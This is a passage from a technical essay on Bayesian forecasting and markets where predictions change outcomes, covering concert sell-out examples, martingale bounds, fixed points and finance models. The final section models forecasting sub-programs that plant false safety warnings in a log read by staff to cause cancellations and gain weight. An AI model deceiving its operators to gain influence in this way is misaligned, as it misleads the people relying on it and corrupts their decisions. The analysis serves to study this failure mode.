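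At λ = 0.25, for example, about 60% of concerts sell out while B dominates the forecast, which is below A's 70% but twice B's 30%. A's log odds start at −4.6 and rise by about 0.17 a week at first, then faster as its growing weight raises the forecast. On the average path, A reaches equal weight with B in about 24 weeks, compared with 14 without feedback.

At λ = 0.75 the condition becomes $w > 1/3$. While B dominates, only 40% of concerts sell out, so B scores better than A and its lead tends to grow. But B is inaccurate both in place and if in charge, because it forecasts 0.3 when the true probability is 0.4. A is accurate if in charge, because publishing 0.7 would make 70% of concerts sell out. The website would also forecast better if it followed A, with an average log loss of 0.61 a week instead of 0.70. Bayes' rule can't account for this because it depends only on losses in place.

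#### How often A escapes

A can still take over at λ = 0.75 if a lucky run of sell-outs carries its weight past one third. To find how often this happens, we can treat the odds as a position on a ladder. Every sell-out moves A up one rung and every other week moves it down one. Number the starting rung 0, and let $r_k$ be the probability of a sell-out on rung $k$. If $h_k$ is the probability that A eventually takes over from there, then

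$$h_k = r_k\,h_{k+1} + (1-r_k)\,h_{k-1}$$

because A must go to one of the two neighbouring rungs. Rearranging gives the birth–death formula, which links each gap between rungs to the gap below it:

$$h_{k+1} - h_k = \frac{1-r_k}{r_k}\,\bigl(h_k - h_{k-1}\bigr)$$

We can set the gap just below rung 0 to 1 and calculate all the others from it. The gaps below the start are 1, 0.67, 0.45 and so on, and they add up to 3.02. Those above it are 1.48, 2.16, 3.04, 3.96, 4.48, 4.08, 2.88 and then ever smaller numbers, with a sum of 25.17. The probability of taking over is zero at the bottom of the ladder and one at the top, so from rung 0 it is

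$$\frac{3.02}{3.02 + 25.17} \approx 0.107$$

A therefore takes over in about 11% of runs. By the same calculation, if A gets a lucky start in which sell-out weeks outnumber other weeks by four, its weight rises to 23% and its chance of taking over rises to 48%. With a lead of five, its weight is 41% and its chance is 64%.

| Feedback strength λ | Sell-outs while B dominates | Weight above which A gains on average | Chance that A takes over from 1% |
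|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | any | 100% |
| 0.25 | 60% | any | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | any | 100% |
| 0.6 | 46% | 17% | 41% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 44% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 1% |

At exactly one half, A still takes over eventually, but this can take an extremely long time because its advantage almost disappears when its weight is small.

Without feedback, a low starting weight only delayed the accurate component. When λ is above 0.5, it also lowers that component's chance of ever taking over. *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2021) develops a method for problems like this one, where the data depend on current beliefs and the hypotheses may all be false. The method is to find a power of the odds that does not rise on average. In our example at λ = 0.75, when A's weight is very small, A's odds rise by a factor of 7/3 with probability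 0.4 and fall by the same factor with probability 0.6. Raised to the power 0.48, that factor becomes 1.5, and the average change is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 / 1.5 = 1. A's chance of taking over therefore shrinks roughly as the 0.48 power of its starting weight. If that weight is one in a million, the chance is about 0.13%.

B's success also depends on the wide gap between the two hypotheses. Suppose the list had a hypothesis at every hundredth from 0.30 to 0.70. When the 0.30 hypothesis dominates, 40% of concerts sell out, so the 0.40 hypothesis gains weight. Once that one dominates, the rate rises to 47.5%, so a hypothesis near 0.47 gains weight, and so on upwards. If neighbouring hypotheses are δ apart, the climb stops when the forecast is within about $\delta/(2(1-\lambda))$ of 0.7, which here is at about 0.68. A might still never dominate, but the published forecast would end up nearly right.

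### When the forecast alone decides

At λ = 1, the probability of a sell-out is whatever the website publishes, and the underlying 70% has no effect. A's expected weight after the next concert is then

$$\mathbb{E}[w'] = \sum_x m(x)\,\frac{w\,p_A(x)}{m(x)} = w\sum_x p_A(x) = w$$

The forecast $m(x)$ is both the true probability of the outcome and the denominator in Bayes' rule, so it cancels when we calculate a component's expected next weight. That expected weight always equals the present weight, which makes the weight a martingale. For example, if A has a weight of 1%, a sell-out has a probability of 0.304 and would raise the weight to 2.30%. If there is no sell-out, which has a probability of 0.696, the weight would fall to 0.43%, so the expected weight is still 1%.

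This also determines how often each hypothesis takes over. By a theorem of Joseph Doob, a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must converge. A's weight can't converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because every concert changes the odds by a factor of 7/3, so it converges to 0 or 1. Its average stays at 0.01, so A takes over with probability exactly 1%. By the same argument, with any number of distinct hypotheses, each takes over with probability equal to its initial weight.

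The average logarithm of the odds moves in favour of whichever hypothesis leads. This is consistent with a constant average weight because A's rare gains are larger than its frequent losses.

Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, explain that the martingale result is of limited use in ordinary learning because it holds when the data follow the forecaster's own mixture of hypotheses, and real data generally come from somewhere else. At λ = 1 the data do follow that mixture, because the website's forecasts generate them. The results are statistically identical to those of a lottery that picks A with probability 1% or B with probability 99% before the first concert, then generates every concert's outcome from that hypothesis. If B takes over, 30% of concerts sell out in the long run, and the record would contain no evidence that B had been wrong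 or that 70% had ever been possible.

Pólya's urn, which Massari used in his market with infinitely many traders, works in this way too. Each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour, so if $a$ of the $n$ balls are red, the expected fraction of red after the next draw is

$$\frac{a}{n}\cdot\frac{a+1}{n+1} + \frac{n-a}{n}\cdot\frac{a}{n+1} = \frac{a}{n}$$

so the fraction is a martingale. The link to Bayesian mixtures is exact. Take a forecaster who considers every fixed probability of red between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. After $s$ reds in $t$ draws, this forecaster's probability for the next red is $(s+1)/(t+2)$, which is also the fraction of red balls in an urn that began with one of each colour. The urn is therefore a mixture at λ = 1 with a continuum of hypotheses, and its fraction of red is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Early draws matter most: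 the first changes the fraction from 1/2 to 1/3 or 2/3, while the thousandth changes it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

### Self-defeating forecasts

Suppose people who see a high forecast assume that they won't get a ticket and make other plans. With full feedback, the probability of a sell-out is $1-m$, or $0.7 - 0.4w$, which is above one half when A has less than half of the weight and below one half when A has more. Outcomes therefore tend to favour the hypothesis with less weight, and the weights tend to return to 50% each.

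Starting from 1%, A's weight at first climbs almost as fast as it would without feedback, because B's low forecasts fill the hall about 70% of the time. Once the weights are near balance, they keep fluctuating. The ladder from the previous calculation also gives the long-run frequencies. If the hypotheses start with equal weights, A's weight is at 30%, 50% or 70% in about 54% of weeks, and below 1% in only about 1% of weeks. An unlikely series of concerts will eventually push either weight below any given level, so neither hypothesis survives under the definition in the first section, although the feedback always brings the weaker one back.

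Without feedback, two tied hypotheses take turns holding almost all the weight, as the equally accurate traders do with wealth. Esponda and Pouzo describe a classic example from Robert Berk, in which one hypothesis gives a fair coin a 0.25 probability of heads and the other gives it 0.75. The hypotheses are equally wrong, so the log odds follow a random walk with no average direction. Self-defeating feedback pulls the log odds towards the middle, while strong self-fulfilling feedback pushes them away from it.

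Partial feedback shows how much strength coexistence needs. If the forecast sets only a share λ of the probability, then

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,q + \lambda\,(1-m) = 0.7 - 0.4\,\lambda\,w$$

and A gains whenever $\lambda w < 1/2$. Below λ = 0.5 this is always true, so A takes over, though its forecasts are then too high. At λ = 0.25, it keeps giving 0.7 while 60% of concerts sell out.

At λ = 0.75, both hypotheses survive, with A's weight staying near two thirds. At that weight, the website publishes a forecast of 0.567 and half of the concerts sell out. A forecast of 0.529 would have come true, but Bayes' rule does not move the weights towards it. The weights balance where the two hypotheses have equal expected losses, and the average of their two wrong forecasts need not be right at that point. With full feedback, the average is right only because the example is symmetrical.

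Chan also considers "reversion", in which extreme forecasts move the probability towards one half, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay home. In Chan's formula, a forecast of either 0.3 or 0.7 would lower the sell-out rate only from 70% to 66.8%. Hypothesis A would come to dominate the mixture, because feedback this weak does not change which hypothesis scores better.

### A hypothesis that is always right about the present

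A does badly at λ = 0.75 because it is accurate only when it determines the website's forecast. Suppose the list also contains a hypothesis C that always gives the true probability under the website's current forecast. If 40% of concerts would sell out under that forecast, C gives 0.4. C's probability adjusts when the forecast changes, so C is accurate every week, whatever the website forecasts.

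This protects C's weight, however small it is at the start. Let $v$ be its weight and $r(x)$ the true probability of each outcome, which is also C's forecast. After outcome $x$, the new weight is $v' = v\,r(x)/m(x)$. The expected value of its reciprocal is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{v'}\right] = \sum_x r(x)\,\frac{m(x)}{v\,r(x)} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_x m(x) = \frac{1}{v}$$

so $1/v$ is a martingale. (If some outcomes are impossible, the sum leaves them out and the average can only be lower, which strengthens the result.) We can now apply an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, in the work that, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), first formulated this kind of martingale test. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events, gives a short proof, which goes as follows here:

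1. Let $M_t = v_0/v_t$, the factor by which C's weight has fallen since the start. It begins at 1.
2. Follow $M_t$ until it first reaches $1/\varepsilon$, then freeze it. In any later week $N$, the average of this stopped value is still at most 1.
3. In every run that has stopped by then, the value is at least $1/\varepsilon$. The probability of having stopped, multiplied by $1/\varepsilon$, therefore cannot exceed 1.
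4. This holds for every $N$, so the probability that C's weight *ever* falls to a fraction ε of its start is at most ε.

If C's weight starts at 1%, the chance that it ever falls to 0.1% is at most one in ten, and to 0.01% at most one in a hundred. $M_t$ can be thought of as the wealth of a gambler who bets against C at odds that are fair according to C's forecasts. A gambler in a fair game has at most a one in ten chance of ever multiplying their stake by ten.

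The proof requires only that C's probabilities are correct given everything that has happened so far, and the published forecast is a result of that history. It doesn't use λ or the shape of the feedback. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, proved the martingale property for data that may depend on earlier data in any way. They use it to build sets of hypotheses that contain the truth at all times with a chosen probability, by discarding any hypothesis whose weight falls too far below its starting value. In one example, they draw without replacement from an urn of 650 green balls and 350 red ones, and after 61 draws they could conclude with 95% confidence that green was in the majority. *Convergence and Stability of Coupled Belief–Strategy Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2022) uses the same property in games where players' beliefs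 determine their strategies, which generate the data.

The bound holds in this form only if C is exactly right. The guarantee is weaker for a hypothesis that is an average over many possibilities. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) points this out for experiments that compare two versions of a product. The probability of wrongly rejecting a real effect in these experiments stays within the bound on average over the possible effect sizes, but it can exceed the bound if the true effect is small.

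#### Why survival need not bring influence

Ville's inequality only limits how far C's weight can fall. On average, the logarithm of C's weight grows each week by the relative entropy from the true probability to the published one, $D(r\,\|\,m)$, so C gains only while the website is wrong. Since a weight can't exceed 1, the expected total of these gains over all weeks is at most $\ln(1/v_0)$, or 4.6 nats if C starts at 1%. The website's errors must therefore shrink toward zero. This can happen because C gains influence and corrects the forecast, or because the forecast becomes right without C.

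At λ = 0.75, C does gain influence. Suppose the list has only B, with 99% of the weight, and C, with 1%. C first gives 0.401, which is only slightly better than B's 0.3, so its log odds rise by just 0.023 a week. As C's weight grows, the published forecast rises, more people book, and C's own number rises too. On the average path, C has as much weight as B after about 160 weeks, and the forecast then continues towards 0.7. C reaches that number by being right about every forecast along the way, whereas A, which gives 0.7 from the beginning, usually vanishes.

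At λ = 1, the result is the opposite. C gives the same probability as the website's published forecast, because that is the true probability. Its likelihood therefore equals the mixture's after every concert, so Bayes' rule leaves its weight at 1% for ever. C also has no effect on the forecast, since it repeats the average of the other hypotheses. The lottery between those hypotheses, described above, determines whether 30% or 70% of concerts sell out.

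The same can happen when feedback is less extreme. In the bank-run example from the first section, 0.1 is one of the three forecasts that come true. Suppose the hypothesis that gives 0.1 already holds 99% of the weight and C holds 1%. C then also gives 0.1, so it gains no weight. C would also have given the right answer for any other forecast, but the newspaper never publishes a different one.

### Forecasts that come true once published

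So far, C has simply known the right number. To calculate it, C has to solve a circular problem, because its own forecast is part of the published one. Let $f(m)$ be the probability of the event when the website publishes $m$, and let $b$ be the average forecast of the other hypotheses. C's forecast $c$ must satisfy

$$c = f\bigl(v\,c + (1-v)\,b\bigr)$$

A number that a function returns unchanged is a fixed point of the function. In the self-fulfilling concert example, $f$ is a straight line, and we can solve for $c$ directly:

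$$c = \frac{(1-\lambda)\,q + \lambda\,(1-v)\,b}{1-\lambda v}$$

With λ = 0.75, $v$ = 0.01 and $b$ = 0.3, this gives the 0.401 used above. If C held all the weight, it would have to publish a fixed point of $f$ itself, that is, a forecast that comes true.

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked when such a forecast exists. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which can't change events, from public ones, which can. They and Herbert Simon showed that a correct public prediction always exists if the response to it is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast never cause sudden jumps in the outcome. Simon's argument uses a graph of the actual probability against the published one, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. The curve can't be below the diagonal at a forecast of 0 or above it at a forecast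 of 1, so an unbroken curve must meet the diagonal somewhere.

For events with more than two outcomes, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself has at least one fixed point. The probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form such a set.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point, but there may be more than one. The fixed point is unique if any change in the forecast changes the outcome probability by at most some fixed fraction, less than 1, of that change. The concert example meets this condition whenever λ is below 1, and its only fixed point is 0.7. The bank-run formula does not meet it, because its slope reaches about 1.25, and it has three fixed points. C's own circular problem is still easier when C has little weight, because changing $c$ moves the published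 forecast by only a fraction $v$ as much. In the bank-run case, C has a single consistent answer as long as it holds less than about 80% of the weight. Above that, several answers can be consistent, and a rule is needed to choose among them.

If the response is not continuous, there may be no fixed point. Suppose concerts sell out 90% of the time after any forecast below 0.5 and 10% of the time after any other, so that no single forecast is accurate. If a forecaster instead chose at random between 0.49 and 0.51, half of the concerts would sell out. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves more generally that randomised forecasts can pass a chosen set of accuracy tests under any response, even a discontinuous one, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani had shown that correct forecasts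 exist, but not how to find them efficiently.

#### Finding a fixed point

One way to look for a fixed point is to publish a forecast, see what probability results, publish that, and repeat. Treutlein and Hudson, two of Oesterheld's co-authors, note that this converges from any starting forecast if the response always shrinks changes in the forecast by at least some fixed factor. In the bank-run example, starting from 0.4 gives 0.355, then 0.304, and eventually 0.1. The method fails for fully self-defeating concerts, where 0.3 leads to 0.7 and 0.7 leads back to 0.3. Small steps toward the observed outcomes work there. Treutlein and Hudson proved that such steps converge to a nearby fixed point if the slope of the response there is below 1, even if it is steeply negative.

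They also showed that many small forecasters can come close to a fixed point without anyone searching for one. In their model of a prediction market, each trader $i$ has a fixed weight $w_i$ and submits a forecast $p_i$. The market publishes the weighted average $m$, the event occurs with probability $f(m)$, and each trader receives a proper score. Everyone knows $f$. A trader can raise its expected score by being accurate or by moving the outcome. With log loss, setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives

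$$p_i - f(m) = w_i\,f'(m)\,p_i(1-p_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

A trader's error is proportional to its weight. If all the weights are small, every trader's forecast is close to the true probability, and so is the published average. The average must therefore be close to a fixed point.

With λ = 0.75 in the concert example, 100 equal traders would publish 0.705 in equilibrium, and 70.4% of concerts would sell out. Ten equal traders would publish 0.763, and 74.8% of concerts would sell out. Two equal traders would publish 0.94, and 88% of concerts would sell out, because each trader would have a strong incentive to make the event more predictable. The model covers a single round, so it does not describe how weights would change over time. Treutlein and Hudson also did not establish when an equilibrium exists.

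In a market with both large and small traders, the large ones can keep the published forecast away from any fixed point. The small traders still give nearly the true probability, so their forecasts are a better guide to how likely the event is than the market's forecast. Treutlein and Hudson point out that this would no longer hold if everyone relied on the small traders' forecasts, because the event would then respond to them.

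## Markets in which prices or opinions change the outcome

Most share trading takes place between investors and brings the company no money, so a share price affects the company's business only if somebody reads it and behaves differently. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2011) lists many people who might, including managers, lenders, customers, employees and regulators. They can all treat the price as evidence about the company's prospects, and managers' pay often depends on it. The investor George Soros calls the resulting feedback "reflexivity". These reactions can reinforce one another. If a supplier is more willing to stay when customers are staying too, a small fall in the price can drive away both. *Feedback from Stock Prices to Cash Flows* (Subrahmanyam and Titman, 2001) showed that such cascades can turn minor price moves into large changes in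 a company's value.

The standard selection result assumes that trading does not affect the outcome. If it does, traders who share a mistaken belief may partly make it come true.

### Investors who make the same mistake

Hirshleifer, Subrahmanyam and Titman (2002), in *Feedback and the Success of Irrational Investors*, asked whether people who trade on irrelevant information can profit from this. Their model has two companies with complementary products, such as a computer maker and a software developer. Investors trade only the computer maker's shares. Each share eventually pays

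$$F = \theta + \varepsilon + k\,C$$

where θ is the underlying demand for computers, ε is a risk that nobody can foresee, $C$ is the amount the software developer invests, and $k$ is the value that each unit of this investment adds to the computer maker. The developer cannot observe θ, so it estimates θ from the share price and invests in proportion to the estimate. A higher share price therefore leads to more software, which makes the computers more valuable. The parameter $k$ measures the feedback, although unlike λ it can exceed 1.

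The irrational traders follow a signal η that has nothing to do with θ, such as a meaningless pattern in a price chart. They believe that the share will pay η + ε, and they know nothing about the feedback. In the simplest version of the model, events unfold as follows when η is positive:

1. On the first date, a fraction $M$ of the irrational traders finish their analysis and buy. Liquidity traders, who buy or sell for reasons unrelated to the company, such as a need for cash, place orders too. No informed trader is active yet, so the market makers, who set the price equal to the expected payoff, leave it unchanged.
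2. On the second date, the other irrational traders reach the same conclusion and want to buy. Informed traders, who know θ, arrive at the same time. The market makers see only the combined orders and cannot tell how much of the buying reflects real demand, so they raise their estimate of θ.
3. The software developer draws the same inference from the price and invests more. The market makers anticipate this, so each unit added to the estimate of θ adds 1 + $k$ to the price.
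4. The early irrational traders sell at the higher price, while everyone else waits for the payoff.

Suppose that a quarter of the irrational traders are early, and that all the variances and the traders' risk aversion equal 1. The model's formulas then give these expected profits per trader:

| Feedback $k$ | Early irrational | Late irrational | Average irrational | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
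| 0 | 0.21 | −0.21 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.63 | −0.21 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 1.26 | −0.21 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 3.37 | −0.21 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

Late traders lose the same amount however strong the feedback is, because it raises the price they pay and the payoff they receive equally. Early traders bought before the price moved, so they collect the whole rise, which grows in proportion to 1 + $k$. They earn more than the informed traders once $k$ passes about 1.6. An irrational trader who does not know in advance whether they will be early or late makes a profit on average if

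$$k > \frac{1-2M}{M}$$

which is 2 in this example. (The formula assumes that fewer than half are early, since otherwise too few people arrive later to push up the price.) Above $k$ = 12.5, the average irrational trader does better than the average informed one. In the full version of the model, some informed traders can also trade on the first date, and a numerical example there puts the crossover at about 12. That is very strong feedback, since every unit the developer invests must add twelve units to the value of another company. Much weaker feedback is enough to make the shared mistake profitable.

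The early traders' gains come from the liquidity traders on the first date, who lose the same amount on average. The irrational traders don't need to understand any of this. Their signal happens to predict the orders that similar people will place later, and Hirshleifer and colleagues call it "pseudo-information" because it can be worth more than real information about demand.

Strong enough feedback can make the irrational belief correct on average. In the example, the expected payoff given the signal is 0.21$k$η. Without feedback this is zero, so the signal doesn't help predict the payoff. At $k$ = 4.75 it equals η, which is what the irrational traders believed without justification. They still earn less than the informed traders, who know θ.

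Accuracy in place therefore still pays in this model, since the informed traders earn 0.55 at every level of feedback. But with feedback, knowing the company's underlying demand is no longer the only valuable kind of accuracy. A rational trader who knew η on the first date could have made the same profitable purchase as the early irrational traders.

The model does not show that irrational traders would survive. It covers a single episode and measures expected profit, which can be positive even for a trader who is heading for ruin, as the betting market showed. Its traders also place bets whose size does not depend on their wealth, so losses do not reduce their later influence.

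The usual tests of market efficiency would not detect a problem either, because the price follows a random walk and nobody can profit from public information alone. But the developer invests less wisely because the price mixes η with θ. In the example, learning from the price adds 0.22 to the expected value of the developer's investment opportunity, compared with 0.25 if the irrational signal never varied. Knowing θ would add 0.50.

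### Why informed traders may not sell on bad news

In November 2000, newspapers reported that Coca-Cola was negotiating to buy Quaker Oats. Coca-Cola's shares fell 8% that day and 2% the next, and its board then rejected the deal, possibly because of the fall. The shares rose 8% the following day. Traders who had bet against Coca-Cola because they thought the purchase was a mistake lost money, even if they were right. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2015) use this case to introduce a model in which feedback discourages well-informed traders from acting on bad news.

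Suppose a company is worth 12 more in a good state than in a bad one, and the two states are equally likely. Its manager does not know the state and can expand, cut back or do nothing. Expanding in the good state or cutting back in the bad one adds 3 to the company's value, and the opposite choice subtracts 3. Either change has a small cost, which we can ignore. There is a one-half chance that a speculator is present, who knows the state and can buy or sell one unit of stock. A noise trader buys one unit, sells one or does nothing, each with equal probability. The manager and the market maker see only the total of the traders' orders.

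If the speculator sells on bad news, the profit depends on the noise trader:

- If the noise trader also sells, the two sales reveal the bad news completely. The price falls to the true value and the speculator earns nothing.
- If the noise trader buys, the orders cancel out. The price stays halfway between the two states, and the speculator earns 6.
- If the noise trader does nothing, a single sale lowers the probability of the good state to one third. With no reaction from the manager, the price would be 4 above the true value. With feedback, the manager cuts back, which adds 3 in the bad state and subtracts 3 in the good one. The two states now differ by only 6, so the price is only 2 above the true value.

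With feedback, the average profit from selling falls from 3.33 to 2.67. A speculator whose trading cost is 3, including the profit they could have made elsewhere, would sell without feedback but not with it. They would still buy on good news, because that earns 4 on average.

The market maker allows for the manager's reaction, but this does not cancel the effect. The speculator's advantage comes from knowing the state rather than from predicting the manager, and the state matters less to a company that has cut back. If correcting the investment were worth more than half the difference between the states, the speculator would lose money in the third case even before trading costs.

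Bad news therefore reaches the price more slowly than good news, and managers go ahead with some projects that an informed seller could have stopped. When the speculator is present but does not sell on bad news, the company in the example is worth about 1 less on average than if they traded in both directions. Edmans and colleagues cite some evidence for the first step in the argument, Luo's 2005 finding that companies are more likely to cancel an acquisition if the market reacts badly to it. They acknowledge that the missing sales are much harder to observe. Those who lost money on Coca-Cola had presumably expected the deal to go ahead, whereas the model describes speculators who expect the correction and so never sell.

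This feedback makes trading self-defeating for a speculator with bad news. The standard model of selection assumes that traders take outcomes as given, but this speculator is large enough to change what the manager does. The speculator has correct information and can avoid a loss by staying out of the market. But then the price remains less accurate than the speculator's information, and the speculator does not grow richer from the bad news.

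### An economy in which the truth is the average opinion

In both of those models, some fact about the company exists before anyone trades. Bouchaud and Farmer (2020), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, model an economy without such a fact. Each period produces a public signal that is either 1 or 0, and the probability of a 1 is the average probability that people assign to it. They give the example of an influential journalist who is as likely to write an optimistic article as the average reader is to expect one. The feedback is fully self-fulfilling (λ = 1), except that every person has equal influence on the outcome.

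In the first version, nobody dies, and people begin with beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each outcome moves every belief a fraction of the way towards it, and this fraction falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of observations. Everyone sees the same outcomes, so the gap between any two people's beliefs shrinks by the same factor. The beliefs of the middle three-fifths of the population initially span 60 percentage points, but after 75 rounds they span less than one.

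Bouchaud and Farmer simulated this with 500,000 people and found the same rapid agreement in each of three runs, but on a different number each time. The average belief follows the same process as the Pólya urn, so early outcomes largely determine where it settles. Everyone becomes accurate by changing their mind, so no one needs to lose influence. But their agreement gives no information about a truth that existed before they started.

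#### Lasting disagreement

In the second version, each person dies with a small probability δ per period, and a newcomer with a random belief takes their place. People also stop giving all past outcomes equal weight. They use constant-gain learning, which moves a belief by a fixed fraction $g$ of the distance to each new outcome, so old observations gradually fade. Bouchaud and Farmer justify this choice with simulations that mixed the two kinds of learner. Whatever the mixture, constant-gain learners forecast better, because newcomers keep shifting the average and old data go out of date. If $s_t$ is the latest outcome, the average belief $P_t$ now follows

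$$P_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\bigl[(1-g)\,P_t + g\,s_t\bigr] + \frac{\delta}{2}$$

The last term is the effect of the newcomers, whose beliefs average one half. It stops opinion from settling permanently at any value.

In the main simulation, a period is a week, people live for about 50 years on average, and $g$ is about 2%, which gives them a memory of about a year. The standard deviation of beliefs across people is then about 4 percentage points, and this disagreement never disappears. Over a very long time, the average belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, but it moves so slowly that one person may never see most of that range. Bouchaud and Farmer call such a process quasi-non-ergodic because long-run averages exist, but people do not live long enough to rely on them.

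Someone who always gives a probability of one half is giving the correct average over many centuries. But if public opinion stays at 80% for a while and market prices reflect this, that person typically loses half their wealth every four weeks.

The learning rule is slightly wrong because it ignores how newcomers pull opinion towards 50%. When the true probability is 90%, this biases the estimate by about 0.8 percentage points, but random outcomes shift it by about 3 points. People would therefore find the bias very hard to notice unless opinion is close to 0% or 100%.

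Bouchaud and Farmer also consider a case in which the true probability is an S-shaped function of average opinion. If the curve is steep enough in the middle, with a slope slightly above 1, opinion stays near one of two values for long periods and then switches abruptly to the other. The typical time between switches grows exponentially as $g$ falls, so a small error in estimating $g$ can make it practically impossible to predict when the next switch will happen.

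#### A price weighted by wealth

People in this economy can bet on the next signal, and they divide their money according to their beliefs. While they live, their wealth therefore changes by the same rule as in the Arrow market, and the price is again the wealth-weighted average belief. But the true probability is the unweighted average belief, so a rich person can move the price a lot but has no more effect on the signal than anyone else.

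Suppose three people assign probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 to an outcome of 1, and hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the wealth. The true probability is 0.5, but the price is 0.65. The person in the middle is right and earns about 10% on average. The pessimist is wrong but earns about 30% on average, because the price is too high and the pessimist bets against it more heavily. An outcome of 0 multiplies the pessimist's wealth by 2.3 and the accurate person's by 1.4, while a 1 leaves them with 31% and 77% of what they had. The accurate person's log wealth therefore rises by an average of 0.05 a round, while the pessimist's falls by 0.18. Accuracy about the true probability still gives the fastest typical growth, but the largest fortunes after a few rounds will often belong to people who made bold bets and were lucky.

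Nobody corrects their belief by looking at the price. Each person thinks the market is wrong and expects a profit proportional to the square of their disagreement with it, so they would expect to earn less if they moved closer to the price.

With a million people and 300 years of weekly trading, the price was within 1% of the true probability much of the time, but it was sometimes more than 15% off. Wealth became very unequal even though everyone received the same income. The median person had 39% of the wealth they would have had if everyone had agreed, while the richest 0.1% had at least 50 times that amount. The distribution has a Pareto tail, in which the share of people with wealth above $W$ falls approximately as $W^{-1.4}$, so doubling $W$ cuts that share by a factor of about 2.6, however high $W$ already is.

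A simplified calculation shows where this tail comes from. Suppose each survivor's wealth changes by a random percentage with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ each period, and death resets it to the starting level. A stable distribution with exponent μ then requires

$$(1-\delta)\left(1 + \tfrac12\,\mu(\mu-1)\,\sigma^2\right) \approx 1$$

which gives

$$\mu \approx \frac12\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + \frac{8\delta}{\sigma^2}}\right)$$

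Bolder bets raise $\sigma^2$ and longer lives lower δ. Both changes reduce μ, which makes extreme fortunes more common. In the full economy, gains in successive weeks are correlated, so the formula is only a guide. Bouchaud and Farmer add that a tax redistributing some wealth every period would make extreme fortunes rarer and bring the price closer to average opinion.

#### Why accurate traders do not take over

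The standard theorem depends on small advantages accumulating without limit, but in this economy they accumulate only over a lifetime. If the true probability were 0.5 and the price stayed at 0.505, the log wealth of someone who always knew the true probability would grow by an average of 0.00005 a week, which would increase their wealth by about 14% over 50 years. Larger pricing errors would increase this person's wealth much faster while they lasted, but a lucky gambler can become rich from the same errors far sooner. Most people are also accurate only for a time, because the true probability keeps changing. The rich have the most influence on the price, but they became rich from past outcomes, and their beliefs are often not the closest to the current probability.

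Bouchaud and Farmer consider feedback a secondary cause of this. The most important assumption they drop is that the same traders stay in the market forever. If the true probability followed the same equation for reasons unrelated to anyone's beliefs, traders would see the same data and the market would behave the same way. Feedback keeps the true probability moving, and selection cannot catch up because traders die.

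The person who always knows the true probability would still be well protected while they lived, because the bound on hypothesis C's losses in the concert example also applies to their wealth. If they lived forever, their bets would eventually force the price to match average opinion. But if they started with an average share of the wealth among a million people, and the price was off by only 1%, they would need roughly 5,000 years to become rich enough to move it much.

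## Hypotheses and experts that act to gain weight

In the concert example, a hypothesis could affect ticket sales only through the published forecast. Forecasting programs often have other outputs. Suppose the ticket website's program also keeps a diagnostic log, which the staff read and in which every hypothesis can write comments. Each hypothesis is now a small program that produces a probability and some text. Bayes' rule scores only the probability, but the text may have caused the outcome used to score it.

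A hypothesis gains weight only when it gives the outcome a higher probability than the mixture does, so a comment that made concerts easier for every hypothesis to predict would leave the weights unchanged. A comment raises a hypothesis's weight when it brings about something that hypothesis predicts and the others don't.

Suppose venues normally cancel 1% of concerts, and all the hypotheses say so except one, which has a weight of 1%. It writes a false safety warning in the log and gives cancellation a probability of 90%. The mixture's probability is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0189. If the staff believe the warning and cancel, the manipulative hypothesis's new weight is

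$$\frac{0.01\times 0.9}{0.0189}\approx 0.48$$

A second success raises the hypothesis's weight to 99%. If the staff ignore the first warning, the hypothesis's weight falls to 0.1%, but its log odds rise on average as long as warnings work more than about 34% of the time. The other hypotheses lose weight even though they were right about concerts that nobody interfered with. The published forecast is also less accurate in the week of the first cancellation, with a log loss of 3.97, compared with 0.02 in a week without a cancellation.

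Evolution can produce the same result. A gene that made its carriers give off poisonous gas could spread if the gas harmed carriers slightly less than others, even while the population shrank. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis likewise gains weight when it predicts better than the others do on average, even if the average accuracy of all the hypotheses falls.

A successful manipulation multiplies a hypothesis's weight by more when that weight is low. The first cancellation multiplies the manipulator's weight by 48, but at a weight of 50% the factor would be just under 2, because the mixture would already assign cancellation a much higher probability. But the staff may be more likely to act on warnings from hypotheses with more weight. If the chance that they act on a warning equals the weight of the hypothesis that issued it, a warning from a hypothesis at 1% raises the risk of cancellation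 only to about 2%. A manipulator that keeps forecasting 90% will then almost certainly lose its weight. One that forecasts 2% is accurate in place, so the survival bound for hypothesis C also applies to it. It gains only 0.004 nats a week at first, but its influence grows with its weight, and on the average path it has half the weight after roughly 150 weeks.

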